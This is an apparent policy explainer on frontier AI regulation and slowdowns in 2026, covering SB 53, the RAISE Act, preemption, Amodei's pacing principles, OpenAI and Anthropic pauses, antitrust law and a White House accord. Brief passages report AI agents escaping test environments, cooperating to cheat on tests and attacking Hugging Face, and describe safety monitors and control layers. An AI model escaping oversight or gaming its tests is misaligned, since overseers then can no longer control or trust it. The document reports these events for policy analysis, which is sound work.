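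Supporters of tougher rules disagree about how much time the United States has. Amodei thinks it is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can slow China by other means, such as export controls on advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, is less confident. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead, so domestic law would probably have to come with an international agreement. The dispute is over rules that would delay development by years, since on either view the lead is long enough for a requirement that adds a few weeks.

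Companies also object to following a different law in every state. Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". This concern is fair for AI law in general but less so for frontier-model laws, because New York rewrote its law to match California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the two differ in only a few important ways, so a developer could probably use much the same framework for both. The laws might still diverge, especially once New York's financial regulator starts writing rules.

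### Will federal law override the states?

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called "preemption". In 2025 it considered blocking state AI laws without putting any federal rules in their place, but the attempt failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

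In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year. The draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

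Regular audits would let the government see more than it can under SB 53, where a company mostly reports on itself. But freezing state law for three years is a large concession in a field that changes this quickly, particularly if an auditor who finds a serious problem can't stop a release.

No federal law had overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, which makes broad preemption less likely. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, but it would need Trump's signature, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

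### Amodei's proposal to limit pace by law

Amodei had supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but wrote in June 2026 that transparency was no longer enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the call for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", modelled on the rules for cars, aeroplanes and drugs. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for such a law:

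1. *Risk assessments.* A company would assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and also internal use or training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outside assessors with access close to an employee's would check that the company's safeguards worked as described.
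4. *A speed limit.* For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could make this waiting period much longer.
5. *Pacing.* An agency would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first three principles would mainly help outsiders see what a company is doing. Parekh compares the embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. The power to block training goes further, and Parekh describes it as close to requiring a licence to train.

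Unlike the laws in force, the last two would directly limit the pace of development. Because they would bind every developer in the country, a company that waited wouldn't fall behind domestic rivals. In Gan's model of the race, companies will accept a shared delay for a much smaller reduction in danger than they would require before delaying alone.

The waiting period is also meant to slow the race to train models, where a lead can grow because each model speeds up work on the next. Slowing that feedback would give rivals and regulators more time to react to a company that pulled ahead. The AI Futures Project expects the delay to be useful but to last only months.

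Much would depend on the definitions. A company could try to avoid the speed limit by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, so that none was "significantly" more capable. It could also describe capabilities research as safety research, since the same experiment can serve both. The embedded evaluators would probably have to settle such cases, so they would need to understand the research well enough to judge it.

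Lifland supports the first three principles and likes the waiting period, but disagrees with Amodei about the fifth. Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies can use to improve capabilities, but preferred thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland prefers the limit because an inspector can measure computing power fairly objectively, whereas nobody is yet very good at judging whether safeguards match a model's abilities. Anthropic's own trouble defining a threshold for automated research supports Lifland's view.

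Decisions to block a model would also be contested. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He has reason to worry, because the Department of War used its buying power against Anthropic's safeguards. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputes while the science of measuring risk is so immature, but would still rather give the government the power to block models than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

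Amodei wants the new law to leave existing protections in place. States could go further than the federal rules in most areas, and a company that complied with those rules could still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. That liability would give developers some reason to guard against dangers their regulator had missed. The Texas safe harbour takes the opposite approach and rewards a company for following a recognised procedure.

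## Companies slow down on their own, August to December 2026

No law in force in 2026 had yet made a frontier developer slow down, but OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on new models between August and December, while their rivals were free to continue. This is the closest thing so far to a test of whether one company will wait and risk falling behind.

### OpenAI's pauses

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face and other organisations in July 2026 were agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that they worked together to try to cheat on their tests, and that OpenAI didn't know they had escaped from the test environment. Anthropic and Meta later found similar breaches of their own. Amodei acknowledged in September that OpenAI's agents had hurt nobody and done little economic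 damage, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same tendencies might be able to take over the internet.

OpenAI announced its first pause on 7 August. Its tests of Astra, an unreleased model, had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity, and OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", Li (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold. OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, but kept testing the model. It also delayed Astra's wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

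A broader slowdown followed on 18 August. OpenAI gave two reasons for it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* describes what stopped:

- *Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release.* In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for doing them well. OpenAI paused it for two weeks.
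- *The largest planned run of reinforcement learning on a frontier model.* OpenAI put this on hold without giving an end date.
- *Research in which frontier models could run code or use the internet.* OpenAI had resumed some of this under tighter controls by 18 August, but not much of the work with Astra.

Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to gather evidence about how the models behaved, so OpenAI never stopped training altogether.

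OpenAI's new monitoring system watches the company's models for signs of an attack or data theft. If it raises an alarm and staff can't rule out a breach within 30 minutes, they have to stop the activity. Altman warned that the safeguards take a meaningful amount of computing power. The clearest figure is for monitoring, which is estimated to use roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. Unlike a pause, monitoring ties up resources for as long as the company keeps doing it, and a careless rival doesn't give up any computing power for it. The estimate excludes whatever sales and research OpenAI lost during the pauses.

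OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". But it had launched Astra by 11 September, within five weeks of the first pause. Siddiqui (2026) reported that day in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about a further slowdown that rivals would join. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription, but that was because Astra's users were straining its computing capacity.

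### What Anthropic held back

In September, Anthropic took its first step by giving embedded evaluators permanent access much like an employee's (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. By late November, the evaluators came from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

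Amodei's plan gives embedded evaluators much better access than METR had to OpenAI's o3 in 2025. They don't slow development themselves and have no power to stop a training run, but they could make other promises easier to believe. Someone working inside Anthropic can probably see whether it has started training a model, which a rival can't.

On 30 November Amodei announced three further restrictions, each of which holds back something different.

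Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend and value. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Anthropic will extend the delay if necessary.

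Anthropic recently stopped the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters weren't good enough for more capable models. The hold lasts until the filters improve. Anthropic loses sales in the meantime, but it can still use the unreleased models in its own research. Anthropic says it also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its controls.

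After training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. This gives staff time to study the model first. The company describes the wait as an experiment, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was transferring more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Moving staff may turn out to be a larger sacrifice than the six weeks, because the first group's move has no end date.

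### How much time do these steps gain?

A six-week delay in pretraining sets research back by less than six weeks, because researchers can keep running experiments with help from the previous model and use what they learn when the delayed training run begins. They lose only the extra help the new model would have given them during those weeks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new model would make research 20 per cent faster than the old one does. During the 42-day delay, researchers would fall behind by 20 per cent of 42 days' work, which is 8.4 days' work at the old speed. They could make that up in 7 days with the new model, so the delay would set them back by a week. If the new model made research only 6 per cent faster, the setback would be a little over two days.

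The AI Futures Project's much more detailed model produces a similar estimate. Lifland reports that if research continues, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

A waiting period works the same way, but it applies again each time a company trains a stronger model, so the setbacks add up. They also grow as AI does more of the research. If a new model would double the speed of research, waiting 14 days to use it sets a company back by 7 days. If the model would increase the speed by only 20 per cent, the setback is a little over 2 days.

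The AI Futures Project estimated the effects of waiting periods on two milestones:

| Waiting period | Main assumption | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | The company keeps to it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

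Gould and Bostock used the same group's model to estimate delays to a later milestone, superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day waiting period delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day period by 126 days. Both delays are more than twice as long as the waiting period, which makes sense if a company has to wait several times before reaching superintelligence.

Lifland describes the 60–90-day results as medians of wide distributions, and says it is generous to assume the rule would cover every improvement. Anthropic's actual commitment is weaker than the one in the table, because it is experimental and covers only models that advance the frontier. A delay at one company also doesn't postpone a milestone for the world if a rival reaches it first.

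*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate. If Anthropic leads by three months, launching its next model six weeks late could halve its lead in the market, even though its research has fallen behind by only a few days. Such a delay can therefore hurt a company commercially without doing much to slow the race to train stronger models.

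### What rivals, customers and investors did

Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded with *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that companies should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They also wrote that OpenAI had taken a step similar to Anthropic's with its next flagship model (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

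A company is unlikely to reschedule its most important training run in a few hours, so OpenAI had probably decided to do so before Amodei's essay appeared. The essay may have prompted OpenAI to publicise the decision, but the timing is weak evidence that one company's restraint led to another's.

Anthropic may not have been the only company to slow down, which also complicates the test. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thought safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic was delaying. If that's right, Anthropic lost less than six weeks relative to OpenAI, its closest rival. It's not clear whether Google, Meta or xAI changed their plans.

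OpenAI's customers don't seem to have deserted it after the attack. So many people were using Astra in September that the company had to turn new Pro subscribers away. This is weak evidence about whether customers value caution, since they may have wanted Astra because it was the strongest model they could get. But it suggests that OpenAI's rivals can't count on winning its customers by being safer. There isn't yet comparable evidence about how Anthropic's customers reacted to the hold on releases.

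Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened on 30 November, after Amodei's announcement, Nolan reports. The company had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The rise in Anthropic's share price counts against the idea that investors will always punish a company for waiting. If they had thought a six-week delay would let a rival take Anthropic's place, they should have sold. But the rise doesn't show that investors reward safety. They may have agreed with Lifland that the delay would change little. Rumours that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of breaking encryption could also have moved the price in either direction. And the shares rose 7 per cent at the opening of a single day's trading,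 less than two weeks after they first went on sale, which is too little data to support a general conclusion.

### Did an incident or a rule cause the delays?

A pause after an accident is weaker evidence that a company will wait when waiting hurts it, because carrying on would hurt it too. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI faced angry politicians and possible legal action, and it had to secure its test environments before it could safely run more tests in them. For at least some of its work, waiting had become less harmful to the company than carrying on.

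A pause under an existing rule is more informative. OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best example, because the company had already promised to have safeguards in place while developing a Critical model. It also acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often ambiguous, so a company that waits for proof could continue development for a long time.

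It's still hard to say how much of the slowdown was due to the rule. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only weeks after the attack, when it had good reason to be careful. The two-week pause covered its latest models meant for release, which suggests that the attack prompted it more than Astra's abilities did. Political pressure may also have contributed. TechSpot raised the question of how far OpenAI was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had threatened Senate action against AI companies that didn't slow down. But Sanders published that threat around 10 August, so it can explain only the later steps. OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the rule that helped stop work on Astra may not apply in the same form to the next model.

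Anthropic waited six weeks because it had decided that its next models needed a higher standard of security and alignment, and it found that it didn't yet meet that standard. Amodei says no incident or credible concern about one prompted the wait. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, so no earlier promise clearly required the delay either.

This makes it the most voluntary of the delays, but also the hardest for others to rely on, because rivals cannot know what Anthropic will decide next time. The waiting period is easier to rely on because it specifies in advance what Anthropic will do after training each new frontier model, so evaluators could check whether the company keeps to it.

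Events at OpenAI partly influenced Anthropic's decision. The Hugging Face attack was one of two developments that persuaded Amodei to call for slower progress in September. Anthropic was also under pressure from people worried about AI safety. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones.

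### Are the steps too small?

The new steps look small next to the delay Amodei has argued for. In September Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Amodei argued that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two to do so could greatly reduce the risk. Two or three days is less than 1 per cent of a year, and the four weeks in the AI Futures Project's more favourable estimate is about 8 per cent. But Amodei doesn't expect one company to gain the whole year alone, and is relying on coordination between companies and between governments for the rest.

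Lifland wants to go much further, and the AI Futures Project thinks companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of racing to the front so that others will copy its safeguards. If those safeguards are still "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz believes, rivals that copy Anthropic will race faster without becoming safe enough.

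Other critics doubt that the delay is real. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and was now spending its time and computing power on later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. The embedded evaluators could answer the question more reliably if Anthropic let them publish when it had planned to start the run and what it did with the computing power instead.

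The delay could make the next model safer even if it does almost nothing to postpone dangerous capabilities. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's monitoring or filters. If six weeks of work prevents such a theft, the delay may be worthwhile even though research elsewhere in the company has barely slowed. The AI Futures Project's figure doesn't measure this benefit.

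The other main defence is the "race to the top". Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of how much the practice matters. Amodei also admits that Anthropic has more influence over other companies when it is in the lead, but that taking the lead speeds up the whole field.

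The case for the waiting period as an experiment is stronger. Lifland, who would like a longer one, calls 14 days "non-negligible" and thinks it is good to practise the technique. Nobody has much experience of keeping a company's best model out of part of its own research. Staff will have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research, and evaluators will have to learn whether they can detect violations. It would be better to find these problems in a two-week trial than after a law has imposed 60 or 90 days on every developer. The trial may also show whether Anthropic keeps waiting if a rival releases a stronger model partway through the 14 days.

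## Attempts to slow down together, July to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back models on their own, but their rivals limited how much time this could gain. Over the same months, people at the leading companies tried to arrange a slowdown covering several of them. By early December they agreed publicly that a slowdown might be necessary, but they hadn't agreed on a limit.

### The employees' statement

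On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 a few days later, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories wrote that society may need the option to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

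Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Tens of thousands of people had signed a Future of Life Institute letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause, but no company paused. This time, some of the people asking for the option to slow down ran the companies that would have to do so.

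The signatories were still a small minority of the staff. A count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the share who had signed at 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, was missing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, complained that the wording was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was necessary to get so many senior people to sign. It also meant they didn't have to agree on how much to slow down or who would decide.

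Anthropic had been more specific in June, writing that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause would need an agreed trigger, an agreed condition for ending the pause, and someone to settle disputes. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes both passages.

If several companies really feel this way, they are in an assurance game, and an agreement they all trusted might be enough to slow them down. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to make the same statement, because it gains most when its rivals slow down and it doesn't. That's why Anthropic's condition about verification matters.

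### Amodei's plan and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps, which could overlap. Each company would first let embedded evaluators check its safety practices, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei expected this step to need government support, because some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, chiefly China's.

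Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, whose company had been missing from the July statement, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but thought the details needed work. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

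Altman's promise about evaluators was the only commitment in these replies that an outsider could check. None of the three named a limit or a date. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was even less direct at the White House later that month, saying that "trust and innovation are not in conflict", which doesn't commit anyone to going slower.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies already in front. Both companies slowed some of their work on their own, which partly meets the challenge. But the plan's second step involved companies pacing themselves together, and a company's lawyers might advise against that even if its executives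 were sincere.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, which means companies can't defend them by giving a good reason. Agreements to limit output are among the clearest examples, because competitors that jointly produce less can charge more.

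A joint pause has the same form, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release better products. Felstead cites the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* that courts ordinarily condemn output limits in this way. But the Court applied the rule of reason in that case because college teams can't compete without agreeing on some rules. AI companies would find it hard to use that argument because they can build models without agreeing on anything.

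Safety may not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. But companies can't be sure of that, and finding out could take years of litigation.

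Joint safety testing is easier to defend in court. If OpenAI and Google agree to use the same test of whether their models can help with biological weapons, and to share what they learn, each can still launch whenever it likes. A court would probably weigh the benefits of such an agreement. The legal risk rises if the companies also agree on what each must do after a bad result, or exchange launch plans.

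Felstead illustrates this with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger is under control. The scheme comes in several versions:

- *Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure.* This carries little antitrust risk, because there is no agreement.
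- *Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses.* This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- *The companies formally agree to pause together.* This carries the greatest risk of being illegal *per se*.

The version of a joint slowdown with the least legal risk is also the least likely to work. Han and colleagues' model of the AI race suggests that pledges need a penalty for cheating, and Anthropic wants verification before it pauses. But a plaintiff would use a written commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

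### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs, from California and Florida, want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes subscriptions worth less. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times their proven losses).

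The plaintiffs have no leaked documents. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. They cite his statement that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" as evidence that the companies knew their plan was legally risky. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

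Lehane's statement is probably the most useful of these to the plaintiffs. Endorsing a rival's essay isn't clearly an agreement to do anything, particularly when nobody has named a limit, but weeks of joint work could have produced one. The companies could also have spent those weeks on test methods, which would be much easier to defend. The plaintiffs must also show that any agreement harmed them. They sued only a week after OpenAI launched Astra, a much stronger model, so it may be hard to prove that subscribers were already getting less for their money.

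The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December. The plaintiffs object to competitors setting the pace of AI development themselves. They don't dispute that the companies' safety concerns are real, and they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

Even a weak antitrust case can discourage an agreement if the damages might be large. Suppose a company has 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made the service worth 5 per cent less for six months. The loss is $60 million, and treble damages are $180 million. The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million. In this hypothetical case, the company would risk far more money by agreeing with its rivals to slow down than by breaking its own safety framework once.

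In the two-company example, an agreement to wait raises each company's payoff from 3 to 6. If the companies expect the agreement to bring more than 3 in antitrust damages, they are better off not making it, even if each trusts the other completely.

### An exemption and its alternatives

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Trump administration rejected the idea as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. The request went beyond the narrow waiver for safety conversations that Amodei had described in September.

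The administration's suspicion is reasonable, whatever its motives. A joint slowdown would let the companies spend less on computing power while their customers waited longer for better products. That could be profitable even if AI weren't dangerous, so the companies' enthusiasm for it isn't good evidence that the public needs it. The largest companies could also set limits that suit their plans and hold back smaller rivals. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse", though they propose a way to structure safety talks without an exemption. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the subscribers, thinks private agreements between profit-seeking companies would make AI more dangerous.

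Felstead also opposes a general exemption, because the AI industry is already concentrated, but wants a narrow way for companies to cooperate on safety. The government could provide one in several ways.

Guidance from the antitrust agencies would be the quickest option. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into how competitors may collaborate, and several respondents have asked for protection for safety work. The agencies could explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The Justice Department can also issue a review letter telling companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. A letter could cover one testing scheme without permitting anything else.

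Neither guidance nor a review letter would have stopped the subscribers' lawsuit. Both describe what federal agencies intend to do, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue. Guidance and review letters would probably be enough for joint testing, where the legal risk is modest, but not for a binding pause.

A statute would solve more of the problem. If Congress required every developer to stop at certain capability thresholds, companies that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with each other. This is a reason to prefer a binding rule even apart from the threat of fines. Officials would also have to set the thresholds, or at least approve them, which answers much of the objection to letting competitors choose their own pace. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term.

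### The White House's voluntary route

The Trump administration preferred to deal with the companies without imposing new legal duties on them. Axios reports that it had taken on an unusual role as a gatekeeper after April 2026, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for almost two decades. A federal order in June then set up voluntary testing of frontier models before release.

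This kind of testing largely avoids the antitrust problem, because each company deals with the government and doesn't have to agree on anything with its rivals. But a company can decline a voluntary test, and testing before release does little to slow the race to train models.

On 29 September, eleven days after the subscribers sued, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control. Mascellino (2026) describes them in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

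1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

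This is better designed than the White House pledges of 2023, which had no system for checking whether companies kept them. The first layer also applies during training, before a company decides whether to release a model. If all four layers had been working at OpenAI, the employees who warned that nobody was properly monitoring its newest models could have bypassed the executives and taken their concern to an auditor or the board committee.

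But nobody outside the companies can enforce the accord. An auditor who finds a serious weakness reports it to the company's own board, which can decide to launch anyway. The company faces no penalty for ignoring the auditor, and no official can rule that its controls are too weak. The four layers don't set a level of danger at which a company has to stop, or require it to publish its auditor's findings. A rival would therefore struggle to tell whether a signatory was keeping its promise.

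The six signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. That could lead to a common limit, but the accord doesn't give them an antitrust exemption, and another group of customers could sue over whatever they agreed. The text leaves open whether its measures could become law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu.

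Two of the signatories have since taken steps that fit the accord. Anthropic had evaluators from three outside organisations working inside the company by late November, although it had promised embedded evaluators before it signed. OpenAI published internal measurements of its models on 22 November, and Altman presented them as a contribution to the standards the companies had agreed to develop. Both had stronger reasons than the accord to show they were being careful. OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a secure test environment shortly before the signing, and the company was pausing training for a second time, Fortune reported on 26 September. It's less clear what Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have changed.

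### Limits based on perplexity

To slow down together, companies need a shared measure so that they can agree on what to limit and notice if one of them exceeds the limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. For each token in a test passage, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If the passage has *N* tokens and the model gives the correct ones probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, with *n* = *N*, then

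log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*.

Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 per cent. Their product is 10 per cent, and −ln(0.1)/3 is about 0.77. Perplexity, for which lower is better, is *e* raised to that number, or about 2.15. The model is therefore about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the results OpenAI got when it measured its models on its own internal source code. The third column below converts these results into the probability a model typically gives the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

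| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
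| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor their models better. One possible condition for passing it is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Once developers met the condition, they would agree on the next limit. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki didn't propose a first limit or a starting date.

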